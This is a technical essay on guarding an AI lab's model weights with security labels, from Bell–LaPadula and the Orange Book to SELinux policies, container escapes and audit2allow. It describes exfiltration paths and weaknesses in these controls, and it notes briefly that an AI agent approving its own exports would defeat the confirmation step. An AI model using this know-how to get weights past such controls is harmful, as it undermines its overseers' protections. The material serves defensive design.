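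The central step in the proof is that if one process may write to an object and another may read it, the reader's label dominates the object's label, which dominates the writer's. Any influence between them therefore travels in a permitted direction. The shared disk breaks the first assumption because the employee's error message depends on the amount of free space, which has no label. Real systems have many such shared resources, so the access rules only approximate noninterference.

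Noninterference is also too strict for the dashboard, since even a correct relay lets the researcher's job affect what an Internal user sees. Denning's lattice can't describe the relay either, because flows in a lattice are transitive. If data may flow from the job to the relay and from the relay to the dashboard, it may also flow straight from the job to the dashboard.

Rushby handled this by adapting work by Haigh and Young. In his version, the comparison leaves out only the job's actions that come after the relay's last action. Those actions must not affect the dashboard, while earlier ones may affect it through the relay. His example was a device that encrypts the body of each message but sends the address around the encryption unit unencrypted, with no other path to the network. The policy specifies the path that data must take but not what the programs along it must do, which Rushby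 treated as a separate problem. The company could use his method to prove that loss values reach the dashboard only through the relay, but it would still have to check that the relay passes on only loss values.

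## Multilevel secure operating systems and their deployment record

The US government was using a computer that enforced labels several years before Bell and LaPadula published their rules. A multilevel secure system holds data at several classification levels, serves users with different clearances and prevents data from flowing to a lower level. The Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research into such systems between about 1980 and 2005. Some of the resulting products enforced their rules well, but most agencies now keep a separate network for each level.

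Users had trouble from the start. ADEPT-50, a 1960s system, gave each new file the lowest label that dominated the labels of all the files the user had opened in that session, and limited its access list to people who were on the lists of all those files. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that this list quickly shrank to one person. Military staff at the Pentagon would create or edit a file, close it and find that it had become inaccessible. Under the same rule, a researcher on the AI company's cluster who opened model A's checkpoint and then wrote up a staff meeting in the same session would produce minutes labelled (Weights, {A}).

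### The Orange Book

In the 1970s, the government paid teams of experts to try to break into its computers, and the teams nearly always succeeded. Manufacturers fixed the flaws, but the fixes usually introduced new ones. The Defense Department also owned many special-purpose machines that were becoming hard to maintain. In 1981 it set up a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) to encourage manufacturers to sell secure systems as ordinary products. The centre would evaluate each product free of charge and publish a list of those that passed.

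Schaefer became the centre's chief scientist in 1982 and helped write its criteria, the Orange Book, which came out in August 1983. The Defense Department made it an official standard in December 1985. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, had argued for a single ranking of classes because procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs. Each class from C1 upwards includes the requirements of the classes below it.

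| Class | Main requirements added |
|---|---|
| D | None (the product failed to reach a higher class) |
| C1 | Users log in, and permissions control who may use which files |
| C2 | The system can trace actions to individual users and keeps an audit log |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules cover a defined set of users and files |
| B2 | Labels cover everything that programs outside the trusted computing base can reach, and the developer analyses covert channels |
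| B3 | The trusted computing base keeps security code apart from other code and meets the requirements for a reference monitor |
| A1 | The developer specifies the design formally and verifies that it satisfies a model of the policy |

On a C2 system, the researcher's job could copy model A's checkpoint into the scratch directory, and the log would record who did it. A B1 system would block the write if its labels covered both files. The classes above B1 mostly add evidence that an attacker can't break the mechanism. A1, for instance, has essentially the same features as B3. An early draft had a class A2, which required proof that the finished code matched the design, but the drafting group removed the class because nobody could yet meet that requirement.

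An A1 system is harder to break into than a C2 system, but it doesn't restrict copying between two files with the same label. Schaefer says newcomers often assumed an A1 system would control data better even when all the data had the same label.

### Five systems

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, General Electric and Bell Labs began Multics in the 1960s as a general time-sharing system. Developers added labels with eight levels and eighteen categories in the early 1970s, according to *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024). Neumann, who had worked on the original design, says the labels required few changes to it and slowed the system surprisingly little. Multics later received a B2 rating. The Air Force used it at the Pentagon, and the NSA ran a Multics site called Dockmaster. The last installation, at Canada's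 Department of National Defence, was still running in 2000.

Tom Van Vleck, who helped build the labels into Multics, was less positive in comments that Neumann printed, calling the attempt to use multilevel security on a large shared computer expensive, frustrating and ineffective. On Dockmaster, the attempt led administrators to change the rules locally, including by adding a special category that contained all the others. He thought these changes probably weren't permitted. He also admitted that he never used Multics with the labels switched on.

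Honeywell's SCOMP, or secure communications processor, was a smaller relative of Multics that could keep up to 32 compartments apart. It came out in 1983 and was the first product to receive an A1 rating. Schaefer says the evaluation found and corrected real technical problems, but arguments about vague requirements wasted a lot of time. SCOMP was mainly used in mail guards, which control messages between networks at different security levels. Its successor, the XTS-300, did similar work for a system used to plan American troop movements.

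GEMSOS was a security kernel, a small core of an operating system that enforces the policy. Schell worked on it for many years at Gemini, and it reached A1 as a network component. SRI, an American research institute, had planned to use GEMSOS under a multilevel database called SeaView, but the kernel wasn't ready in time, so SRI substituted a less rigorously designed workstation. Neumann reports that Schell had more recently been trying to revive GEMSOS.

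Digital Equipment Corporation built its VAX security kernel in the 1980s. The kernel had about 50,000 lines of code. It ran a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for each label in use, and a user could switch between them with a few keystrokes. Steve Lipner, who led the project, told Neumann that the developers did their own work on the system for about a year and a half and found it acceptable. He cancelled the project most of the way through the kernel's A1 evaluation because too few customers wanted it. The detailed design documents and code appear to be lost.

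Sun's Trusted Solaris was a compromise known as a compartmented-mode workstation, with assurance requirements between B1 and B2. An intelligence analyst could read Top Secret material in one window and write a Secret report in another, and the system prevented accidental pasting from the first into the second. By 2007, Solaris had become the leading platform for high-assurance servers, a position that none of the A1 systems had reached.

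### Working with labels

Labels made some ordinary tasks difficult, including replying to a message. If an officer reads a Secret message and wants to send an Unclassified reply, the reply starts out as Secret because the officer's session is at Secret, even if it only says "Thursday suits me". Lipner recalls in Neumann's report that users of a trial military message system had to take extra steps to declassify such replies. The developers of Multics extended its mail program to make this easier, but the extension became part of the trusted computing base. They claimed that it added little risk, and Lipner remembers being sceptical.

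Developers often had to rewrite existing applications. Oracle's database, for example, kept data for all its users in one shared area of memory, which would have let information pass between levels in SeaView, so SRI needed a version with a separate area for each user. Other programs failed because the system raised their label while they were running. A program could open a temporary file at one label, read something more sensitive, and then be unable to write to that file.

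Writing to a higher level caused a different problem. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, an Internal job may add a record to a log at (Weights, {A}), but the system can't safely tell the job whether the record arrived. A reply would carry information down, since it might reveal that the disk was full or that a certain file existed. Ordinary internet connections depend on acknowledgements, so both ends need the same label.

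In a statement that Neumann included, Steve Bellovin uses an online shop to show how awkward this becomes. Customers connect from the public internet, so the shop's web server has to run at the lowest level. To protect customers from one another, the shop would need a separate category for each customer and a way to verify who may use it. Part of the web server would also have to be trusted to start each session with the right label.

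Schaefer says that he and his colleagues couldn't persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on its own approved list. Customers also switched off security features. The audit functions in RACF, an IBM security package, had been the model for class C2, but IBM let customers turn auditing off to improve performance. The centre therefore gave RACF the lower C1 rating, which no other product ever received. During the coronavirus pandemic, British ministers held cabinet meetings on Zoom because they couldn't take home the government's encrypted video terminals, which were classified.

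The evaluations were slow. When a requirement was unclear, the centre went through rounds of proposals, comments and revisions that could take from weeks to years. It treated the answer as a precedent for later products. According to Schaefer, these decisions always seemed to add requirements, even for products already under evaluation. By the time a product passed, the manufacturer was often selling a version several releases newer. Sometimes the hardware became obsolete before the evaluation finished, and the manufacturer abandoned the project.

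Because each rating included the requirements of every lower one, the scale could also produce odd results. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system, met the design and verification requirements for A1, but its kernel couldn't distinguish between people using the same virtual machine. It would therefore have failed the C1 and C2 requirements on individual users and received a D, the lowest rating.

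### Purple Penelope

In the 1990s the British Ministry of Defence tried to adapt security labels to normal office work. It wanted to use current commercial software and connect its systems widely. But Wiseman and Whittaker write in *A New Strategy For Cots In Classified Systems* that products with mandatory labels tended to be unfinished or too old to run the latest applications. The ministry therefore built Purple Penelope, a prototype based on Windows NT, in which users could change the labels on their own documents.

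The system checked these labels when data left a group of users or entered shared storage. For example, it would reject a message that sent a document marked as closed to foreigners to a mailing list with a foreign member. A user also had to approve each export over a trusted path, a connection between the user and the security software that other programs can't imitate or intercept, so a Trojan horse that tried to send a file secretly would trigger an unexpected confirmation request.

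Wiseman and Whittaker acknowledged that mandatory labels give more protection on their own. But they argued that in practice such labels classify too much data too highly, so every system needs a tool for lowering them, and that this tool removes much of the advantage. They illustrated this with a log from a conventional B1 system. A user opens a Secret file of plans in the morning and saves an expenses claim in the afternoon. The system labels the claim Secret because the word processor has already read the plans, so the user lowers it to Unclassified, prints it and deletes the file. A spy who pasted the plans into the "expenses" document would leave the same log. Wiseman and Whittaker proposed keeping copies of all printed documents and emails, so that an investigator could see what had left.

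This argument is convincing for office documents, which people often have good reasons to reclassify, but weaker for model A's checkpoint. A researcher may need to export graphs and test scores every day but almost never needs to export the weights, so the company could withhold the right to lower the checkpoint's label.

Purple Penelope's confirmation step would help an honest researcher who had installed a tampered package, but a dishonest one would approve the export anyway. Wiseman and Whittaker relied mainly on personnel procedures, limits on each person's access, records and heavy penalties to guard against traitors. The step also requires somebody at the screen, and a training job that runs overnight can't wait for an answer. Letting an AI agent approve its own exports would defeat the purpose. Wiseman and Whittaker wrote that the approach was rapidly gaining favour in the ministry,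 but they were its advocates.

### One network for each level

The usual alternative was to run each system at a single level. In "system-high" mode, every user has clearance for the most sensitive data on the system, and the system protects everything at that level. Guidance from the Department of Defense (1995) described this as normal and listed its disadvantages. Staff needed clearances for material they never used, and multiple terminals on their desks. Harmless information became classified because it was on a classified system. Offices kept several versions of the same database, which soon became inconsistent. People had to review tapes and disks by hand before moving data between systems.

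The Department of Defense recommended multilevel products and said they were already in use, but most agencies kept their systems separate. The US government has one network for Secret data, SIPRNet, and another for Top Secret data, JWICS. The multilevel systems that remain are mostly firewalls and mail guards between networks.

Cost was a major reason agencies used separate networks instead of multilevel systems. According to Lipner in Neumann's report, multilevel security was partly meant to save agencies from buying several computers for each user. Then personal computers and network connections became cheap. A panel of experts had predicted this in a 1972 study for the Air Force, but expected that people would still need secure shared systems because they worked with the same data. Separate networks also let agencies use ordinary, up-to-date software.

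Military information also tends to flow from higher to lower classification levels, which these rules forbid. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* gives the example of an intelligence unit that identifies a target. The unit tells mission planners, who brief a combat unit, which passes details to its maintenance crew. Each group usually works at a lower level than the one before, so the system would block every step unless someone declassified the information.

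Combining two classification levels in one project could be expensive even with separate databases. Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a logistics system that was meant to handle both everyday supplies and secret stores such as nuclear bombs. By the end, almost all the secret information turned out to be static, partly because classification rules had eased after the Cold War, so the RAF put it on a CD and locked it in a safe.

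### Why the systems declined

Schaefer puts much of the blame on evaluation and procurement. Manufacturers couldn't predict how long an evaluation would take or what it would cost, and he believes this drove them out of the market. A procurement officer refused an Air Force request for a B2 system because only Multics could meet the requirement in time, which he considered anticompetitive. Other customers insisted on A1 when B1 would have been enough, and one asked for A2, which didn't exist. Schaefer regrets that, a generation later, almost nobody was using a commercial product as secure as Multics or GEMSOS.

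Lipner, in Neumann's report, gives more weight to the products themselves, saying that poor usability and complexity made the multilevel model impractical or insufficient for almost all applications. Companies didn't classify information the way the government did, so they had little reason to buy such systems, and the government didn't buy them either.

Bellovin goes further and calls multilevel security a dead end. He once tried to build a multilevel system at AT&T to protect sensitive internal data. He gave up because it needed guards in many places to move data between levels, and too many people would have had to write them correctly. He also objects that these systems were designed around a trusted kernel, while most recent security problems have been in applications.

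Neumann thinks the earlier kernels depended too heavily on hardware that attackers could compromise, so he doesn't attribute their record to a lack of buyers alone. He calls full multilevel security for unrestricted use a "pipe dream". He still sees a possible future for small systems in tightly controlled settings, especially on CHERI, a processor design that limits which parts of memory each piece of code can use. Neumann helped develop CHERI, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

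The evidence, mostly recollections by people who worked on these systems, suggests that slow evaluations did serious damage but were probably not the main cause. Schaefer describes intense resistance from customers who found the rules confusing, and faster evaluations wouldn't have changed the rules or stopped computer prices from falling. Even the VAX kernel, which its own developers were willing to work on every day, attracted too few buyers.

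### What carries over to an AI laboratory

A Defense Department task force reported in 1970 that the risk depended heavily on how much programming users could do. As Schaefer summarises its report, systems that only answered fixed types of query were the easiest to protect, and those that let users write any program were the hardest. AI researchers use the hardest kind, because they may run new code every day. The company can reduce the number of researchers who do so by giving others the narrower interfaces that RAND thought sufficient for most uses.

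Researchers who do need the weights will have fewer problems if their work stays at one label. Cryptosmith notes that the designers of multilevel systems wanted existing applications to run safely without changes. This was realistic for programs that read and wrote at a single label, and most difficulties arose when data had to cross between labels. The company could therefore put model A's checkpoint, a scratch directory, copies of approved packages and a private dashboard on one cluster at (Weights, {A}), where researchers could run new code without rewriting it for labels.

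That is the system-high arrangement, and the company would have some of the same problems as the Defense Department. Researchers would need a second login, datasets would exist in two places, and harmless notes written on the cluster would carry the Weights label. Any job could also copy the checkpoint within the cluster, so the protection would depend on the cluster's connections to other systems.

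Deciding what may leave the system is easier when protecting weights than it was when protecting military plans. A secret date or place fits in one sentence, so a short document can be as damaging as a long one. Model A's checkpoint is so large that a small file of test scores can contain only a tiny part of it. The company could release small results after modest checks, as long as it limited their total size. A size limit wouldn't protect the training method, which might fit on a few pages.

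An evaluation that takes years would be useless for research code that changes daily, and even GPU drivers change too often for one. The company could reserve its most careful review for a few programs that rarely change, such as the relay that sends loss values out of the cluster. Researchers could then change their own code without a security review, as long as the kernel and those few programs prevented that code from sending the weights elsewhere.

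## SELinux types and category labels on hosts that hold weights

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) adds mandatory labels to the Linux kernel, so a company doesn't have to buy a special operating system. The NSA presented it to kernel developers in March 2001. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he would accept a general framework able to support SELinux and several rival projects. That framework joined the main kernel in December 2003, according to *Linux Security Modules* by Smalley, Fraser and Vance. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial version of Linux, now turns SELinux on by default, but its default policy mainly confines system services and does little to restrict a researcher who logs in and runs a script.

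### What happens when a job opens the checkpoint

When the researcher's job tries to open model A's checkpoint, the kernel first checks the job's user and groups against the file's ordinary permissions. If these don't allow access, the kernel checks whether the process has a capability (one of an administrator's powers) that lets it read the file anyway. HackerNoon's *Security's moving parts 01 Linux access control mechanisms* quotes the kernel code for this step. If the ordinary permissions deny access, SELinux doesn't apply its own rules or log a denial, according to Red Hat's *Using SELinux*. A log of SELinux denials therefore omits attempts that file permissions already blocked.

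If the ordinary check succeeds, the kernel reaches a hook, a point in its code where it calls the installed security modules. SELinux has already attached one label to the kernel's record of the process and another to its record of the file. SELinux looks for a policy rule that lets a process with the first label read a file with the second. It caches recent decisions to save time.

If SELinux finds a rule, the kernel opens the file. Otherwise the job receives an error, and the audit log gains an entry like this shortened one:

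```
type=AVC avc: denied { read } comm="python" name="model-a.ckpt"
  scontext=user_u:user_r:user_t:s0
  tcontext=system_u:object_r:weights_file_t:s0 tclass=file
```

The entry gives the program, the file, the labels of both and the permission that SELinux refused.

In permissive mode, SELinux logs requests that the policy would deny but lets them through. An administrator can also make a single process type permissive while the rest of the system enforces the policy. An auditor should therefore check for permissive types as well as the system-wide mode.

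Reading a terabyte checkpoint takes many separate read requests after the file is open. SELinux originally rechecked permission at each request. Nakamura changed it to recheck only if the policy or one of the labels has changed since the file was opened. If an administrator changes the checkpoint's label while a job is copying it, SELinux can refuse the job's next read request, but the job keeps whatever it has already read.

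### Contexts and type rules

SELinux's name for a label is a context. The process in the log entry has the context `user_u:user_r:user_t:s0`, which has four fields:

- **User** (`user_u`): an SELinux identity, separate from the person's Linux account, which limits the available roles and levels. It stays the same after login.
- **Role** (`user_r`): limits the types under which the user's processes may run.
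- **Type** (`user_t`): the field that most rules use. The type of a process is also known as its domain.
- **Level** (`s0`): a sensitivity level, optionally followed by categories.

Files have the same four fields, although their role is usually just the placeholder `object_r`.

Type enforcement is the part of SELinux that compares types. Each "allow" rule names the types of the process and the object, the class of object (such as a file or network socket) and the permissions. SELinux refuses anything that no rule allows. According to Pearson's textbook on SELinux, this is why SELinux has no default superuser equivalent to Linux's root account. In Red Hat's example, the Apache web server runs as `httpd_t` and may read web pages, but no rule lets that type read the files of the MariaDB database. An attacker who takes over Apache still can't read the database files, even if the files' ordinary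 permissions are too loose.

This protection depends on giving processes restricted types. Red Hat's default "targeted" policy assigns everyone who logs in, including administrators, to an "unconfined" SELinux user with very few restrictions, so the company would have to assign its researchers to a confined user such as `user_u`. That also prevents them from becoming administrators through the usual commands.

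Flaws in seunshare, a tool for running programs in an SELinux sandbox, show how much the default matters. The policy contains a restricted type for seunshare, but no rule switches the tool to that type when an unconfined user starts it. According to openSUSE's *SELinux Userspace Utilities* (2026), such a user could therefore exploit the flaws to gain root-like privileges, even with SELinux in enforcing mode.

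### A policy for one serving program

Suppose the company wants a single program to load model A and answer requests, and wants no other program to read the weights. The central rules might look like this:

```
type serve_t;          # the running serving program
type weights_file_t;   # files that contain weights
type serve_log_t;      # the program's log files
type serve_port_t;     # the port where clients connect

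allow serve_t weights_file_t:file { getattr open read };
allow serve_t serve_log_t:file { getattr open append };
allow serve_t self:tcp_socket { create bind listen accept read write };
allow serve_t serve_port_t:tcp_socket name_bind;
```

The first two "allow" rules let the program read weights and add to its log. The third lets it use its own network connections, and the fourth lets it wait for clients on one port. A working policy would need more rules, such as those for software libraries and GPU drivers. An administrator would also have to label the checkpoint and the port. The program that installs the checkpoint needs permission to write files of type `weights_file_t`, but not to read them afterwards.

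The researcher's job now sends test questions to the serving program instead of opening the checkpoint. If these are the only rules for the new types, the policy has the following effects:

| Attempt | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's job opens the checkpoint | No | Only `serve_t` may read `weights_file_t` |
| The serving program copies weights to the scratch directory | No | It may write only to its own log files |
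| The serving program uploads weights to the outside bucket | No | It may accept connections but not start them |
| The serving program posts a figure to the dashboard | No | Posting also requires it to start a connection |
| The serving program adds weights to its log | Yes | The rule doesn't limit what it writes or how much |
| The serving program sends weights to a client | Yes | Replies go out through the permitted port |

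The first row is true only if no other rule in the policy grants access. Standard policies have broad rules that let unconfined users reach almost any file type, so the company would have to confine everyone who can log in to the host. The company could also catch a careless change later with a "neverallow" rule, which makes the policy compiler reject any policy that grants a permission the rule forbids.

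The last row shows the most serious gap. SELinux checks the port when the program starts listening but doesn't examine the content of its replies. A tampered serving program could send the whole checkpoint as one reply, which would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

The company can at least restrict who receives the replies. *[PATCH v2] Improve network_support.md* (Miettinen, 2020), a proposed addition to an SELinux manual, describes firewall rules that attach labels to network packets. A policy rule can then let a program send and receive only packets with a certain label. If the firewall applied that label only to traffic to and from one internal gateway, the serving program could send weights to the gateway but not directly to anyone else. The gateway would need its own limit on the size of replies.

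The log needs similar care, because weights written to it could leave the host if another program collects logs and sends them to an outside monitoring service. The Bell–LaPadula rules would require the log's label to dominate the checkpoint's, and would restrict the log collector in turn. Type enforcement has no such requirement. Each of its rules covers only one step, so an administrator has to trace their combined effect, preferably with software. According to KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines alongside containers, a policy for a whole Linux distribution has millions of lines.

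The same freedom helps with the loss-value relay, which needed an exemption from the Bell–LaPadula rules. One rule can let a research job write to a small results file, a second can let only the relay read that file, and a third can let only the relay connect to the dashboard.

SELinux can also enforce a version of the Bell–LaPadula rules, through a separate multilevel policy that uses the level field. Red Hat's version lets users modify files only at their own level, whereas Bell and LaPadula also allowed writing to higher ones. A user with several levels can switch between them, but only from a terminal that the policy treats as secure. By default this includes the machine's own console but not SSH, the usual method of remote login. System administrators can change the security policy unless the company disables a module that lets them do so.

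### Category labels for containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files and network settings. Cloud services often run many containers or virtual machines on one host for different customers, or "tenants". Types alone don't separate these containers or virtual machines from each other. Containers usually run as `container_t`, and their files usually have the type `container_file_t`, so a rule that lets `container_t` read and write `container_file_t` covers every container's files.

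Multi-category security (MCS) separates them by adding categories to the level field. SELinux has 1,024 categories, numbered c0 to c1023, and most virtualisation software gives each instance two of them. The order doesn't matter, so the number of different pairs is:

> 1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2 = 523,776

A process may access a file only if the process has every category on the file. Suppose tenant 1's container and files have the categories c87 and c520, and tenant 2's container has c87 and c640. If tenant 2's container tries to read one of tenant 1's files, SELinux denies the request because the container lacks c520, even though the types match and the file and container share c87.

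Red Hat's *sVirt Labeling* describes the same method for virtual machines. When libvirt starts a virtual machine, it gives the machine's process and disk image the same pair of categories. If an attacker breaks out of one virtual machine into the process that runs it, SELinux still prevents that process from opening another machine's disk image.

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, groups containers that work together into "pods", and all containers in a pod have the same categories. "Super-privileged" containers run as `spc_t`, a type that is exempt from category checks and that SELinux allows to do almost anything. The company should therefore keep super-privileged containers off hosts that hold weights, or review them as part of the trusted computing base.

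According to KubeVirt, no two of its virtual machines on the same node (one machine in the cluster) have the same categories. Virtual machines on different nodes might. If 1,000 containers across a cluster chose their category pairs independently at random, the chance that at least two would match is about 60 percent. A matching pair could let one container read another's files if they use shared storage that keeps SELinux labels. A company using such storage would have to assign categories across the whole cluster.

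MCS categories don't stop an authorized process from copying data. According to Red Hat, users can modify files whose categories are a subset of their own. The same rule lets a container with c87 and c520 write to a file with no categories, which Bell–LaPadula would forbid as writing down. In practice, a scratch directory that every container can use must have no categories. If the company gives the researcher's container access to model A's checkpoint, the container can therefore copy the weights to the scratch directory, where every other container can read them. It can also send them over the network unless a separate rule prevents it.

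The protection is weaker still for people who log in directly. Red Hat's targeted policy applies category checks to containers, virtual machines and a few other uses, but an administrator has to add a rule before those checks restrict ordinary users. Users can also add or remove categories on files they own, so a researcher who owned a copy of the checkpoint could remove its category, just as he could loosen its ordinary permissions.

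In *Why you should be using multi category security your linux containers*, Walsh, a Red Hat engineer who helped develop this use of categories, recommends multi-category security (MCS) over multilevel security for separating containers at different sensitivity levels on the same host. That is reasonable advice for a cloud provider, whose main concern is that one customer might attack another. An AI company also has to worry about what a container does with data it was supposed to read.

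### What happens to the label when someone copies the file

SELinux stores a file's context in an extended attribute, which is metadata that the file system keeps alongside the file's contents. A program that copies the contents may not copy the attribute.

Even on one host, a copy normally gets the default label for its new location. Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* shows that when someone copies a file from a home directory into the web directory, the web server can read the copy. A moved file keeps its old label and the web server can't read it, so Red Hat advises administrators to copy files rather than move them. This relabeling is convenient for web pages but risky for weights. If a backup program may read `weights_file_t` and write to a general backup directory, its copy of the checkpoint will normally have the general backup type. Any program allowed to read ordinary backups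 can then read model A.

Archiving files can also strip their labels. The common archiving program tar keeps labels only if users set the same option when they create the archive and when they unpack it. Otherwise the unpacked files receive a default label.

The Fedora Project's *Enable SELinux Labeled NFS Support* (2013) explains that Linux had to give a whole directory shared over NFS, a common file-sharing protocol, a single label, usually `nfs_t`. Newer versions of NFS can carry a separate label for each file. Haynes, in *Requirements for Labeled NFS*, distinguishes servers that only store and send labels from those that can interpret them and apply a policy. According to VAST Data's *NFSv4.2 Security Labels*, the company's storage system stores labels but leaves enforcement to the machines that use it. If model A's checkpoint were on such a system, a machine with SELinux turned off could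 read it if the server's other access controls allowed it. Every machine that could connect to the storage would therefore be part of the trusted computing base.

Uploading a file to an object store normally sends its contents without its SELinux label. The store applies its own access rules, and a host that later downloads the file assigns its own label. If the researcher's job could upload model A to the outside bucket, the copy there would have no SELinux protection.

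Labels can travel with network traffic, but only between machines set up to understand them:

- **Packet labels**, such as those for the serving program's gateway, exist only inside one host. The Gentoo Wiki notes that they never cross the network interface.
- **CIPSO**, an older standard for labelled internet traffic, sends the sensitivity level and categories but not the SELinux type, according to Packt's *Supporting CIPSO with NetLabel and SELinux*.
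- **Labelled IPsec**, which adds labels to encrypted connections, can identify the full context.

The company could use labelled connections between its own servers, where it controls the policy at both ends, but an outside cloud provider has no reason to honour the labels. According to Packt, on InfiniBand, a fast network often used in GPU clusters, SELinux controls only access to the network port and to partitions (separate sections of the network). It doesn't examine the individual transfers that move weights between GPUs.

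### AppArmor

AppArmor, another Linux security module for restricting programs, mostly identifies files by path, such as `/models/model-a.ckpt`, whereas SELinux uses the file's label. Administrators often find paths easier to understand, and they don't have to label every file before a policy works. A backup copied into a new directory is a problem under AppArmor too, because AppArmor applies the rules for the new path.

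Linux can make the same directory appear at a second path, and an AppArmor rule for the first path may not cover the second. An SELinux label stays with the file under both paths. AppArmor also has no equivalent of SELinux's category pairs. Docker, a common tool for running containers, normally gives all containers the same AppArmor profile and relies on other mechanisms to keep their files separate.

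### Container escapes in 2025 and 2026

A container escape lets a process inside a container take control of the host. If the host holds a checkpoint, the attacker may then be able to read it regardless of the container's SELinux categories. Several recent cases show when SELinux helps.

In November 2025, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three serious flaws in runc, a program that Docker and Kubernetes commonly use to start containers. All three could let a malicious container trick runc into giving it access to special files that control the host's kernel. Sarai compared the protection from SELinux and AppArmor in their usual configurations:

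| Flaw | SELinux | AppArmor |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | Doesn't help | Blocks it |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Should block it | Doesn't help |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Doesn't stop the full attack | Doesn't stop the full attack |

The first flaw is in how runc covers sensitive files to hide them from the container. runc gives the cover the container's own label, so SELinux lets the container use whatever the attacker has put there. AppArmor's default profile blocks writes to those files by path. The second flaw is in how runc sets up the container's console. runc doesn't change the label, so SELinux should refuse the write, while AppArmor's profile permits access to the console.

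The third flaw is worse because runc applies the security label to new containers. An attacker could redirect runc's write so that the container never received its label, which would also remove the protection against the other two flaws. In the full attack, runc uses its own high privileges to write to a dangerous file. Sarai bases his assessment of SELinux and AppArmor on the developers' analysis, and he says only that SELinux "should" stop the second flaw. All three attacks required the attacker to influence how the container was set up, for example through an untrusted container image.

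The evidence from spring 2026 is more favourable, but it comes from Red Hat, which sells the software it tested. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* reports that a marketing manager tried to exploit a kernel flaw known as Copy Fail on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. He became root inside the container within seconds but couldn't reach the host. He credited several protections together, including SELinux, so the test doesn't show that SELinux alone would have been enough. He also said the result might differ for a container that an administrator had deployed.

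His test of a related flaw gives better evidence about SELinux itself. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* describes three attempts on a vulnerable kernel. With the default settings, the attack failed almost at once. With a root user inside the container, SELinux still blocked a necessary step. In the third attempt, he also turned off the filter on system calls (requests to the kernel) and allowed privileged settings. The attack got further, but SELinux refused a write that the attack needed to gain more privileges.

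This result is useful because companies often loosen container settings to make old applications work. But it covers one attack on one system, and a different attack on the same flaw might not need the step that SELinux blocked. The result also probably wouldn't apply to a container running as `spc_t`, because SELinux places so few restrictions on that type.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) says a user inside a container could use a July flaw in the kernel's networking code to read and write any part of the kernel's memory, bypass SELinux, escape to the host and become root. SELinux runs inside the kernel, so it can't reliably restrict someone who can change the kernel's memory.

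Some of the recommended defences also conflict. Sarai suggested user namespaces, which let a process be root inside a container but not on the host, as protection against two of the runc flaws. For the third, he suggested containers that run without administrator rights, which also depend on user namespaces. But Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 lets ordinary users create these namespaces by default, and the July attack depended on this. Red Hat's temporary workaround was to turn the namespaces off, which would stop those containers from working. For companies that relied on them, it recommended installing the corrected kernel instead.

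For model A, the safest response is to keep other tenants' containers off any host that holds the checkpoint. Different categories help separate jobs the company already trusts to some degree, but all the containers on a host share a kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the host.

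## Why administrators disable SELinux

Anyone with administrator rights can usually stop a machine from enforcing its SELinux policy by running `setenforce 0`, which switches SELinux to permissive mode. People mostly do this because a program has stopped working. On a host that holds model A's checkpoint, SELinux would then log forbidden copies but not block them.

### From a failed program to permissive mode

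When SELinux refuses a request, the program usually reports "permission denied", the same error that ordinary file permissions produce. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* therefore tells administrators to check the file permissions first. If those look right, the administrator next checks the audit log. An entry there might show that `httpd_t` is not allowed to read `samba_share_t`, which means little to someone who has never studied the policy.

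SELinux sometimes refuses a request without logging it. Programs and libraries often try to access things they don't need, so standard policies include "dontaudit" rules, which keep these refusals out of the log. An administrator can turn these rules off, but then the log also fills with harmless refusals.

Permissive mode is a sensible test at this stage, because if the program then works, SELinux was causing the fault. The administrator should then correct the policy and turn enforcement back on, but the program is already running and nobody is complaining. Correcting the policy can also take a long time. In a forum comment on *Removing run-time disabling for SELinux in Fedora*, jmclnx (2020) reported spending more than three days with the SELinux tools on one small monitoring service, which still didn't work.

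If an administrator makes only one process type permissive, SELinux still confines the others. But on a weights host that type might be `serve_t`, and SELinux would then no longer confine the program that can read the weights.

### A rule generated from one denial

Instead of turning SELinux off, an administrator can run audit2allow, a tool that reads denials from the log and writes rules to permit them. Red Hat demonstrates it with certwatch, a program that checks for expiring web certificates. SELinux had stopped certwatch from writing to a directory called `cache`. The log entry, shortened, was:

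```
avc: denied { write } comm="certwatch" name="cache"
  scontext=...:certwatch_t:s0 tcontext=...:var_t:s0 tclass=dir
```

From this, audit2allow generates:

```
allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;
```

The program needed access to only one directory, but the rule covers every directory with the type `var_t`, a general type for directories under `/var` that have no type of their own. If `cache` had the wrong label, correcting it would have fixed the fault without widening the policy.

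Red Hat says to look for a wrong label before generating a rule. Its diagnostic tool, sealert, ranks possible fixes. In one example, a web server couldn't read a page with the label for shared network folders. The tool gave a confidence of 92.2 to restoring the page's normal label and 1.41 to generating a new rule, but it printed the commands for both.

Audit2allow writes rules to permit whatever SELinux denied, even if the denial was correct. If SELinux blocks the researcher's job from opening model A's checkpoint, as the company intended, the tool would write `allow user_t weights_file_t:file read;`. After another round or two to collect the remaining permissions, every process running as `user_t` could open any checkpoint labeled `weights_file_t`, if the file's ordinary permissions allowed it. A `neverallow` rule would prevent this only if the host checks such rules when it installs new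 policy modules.

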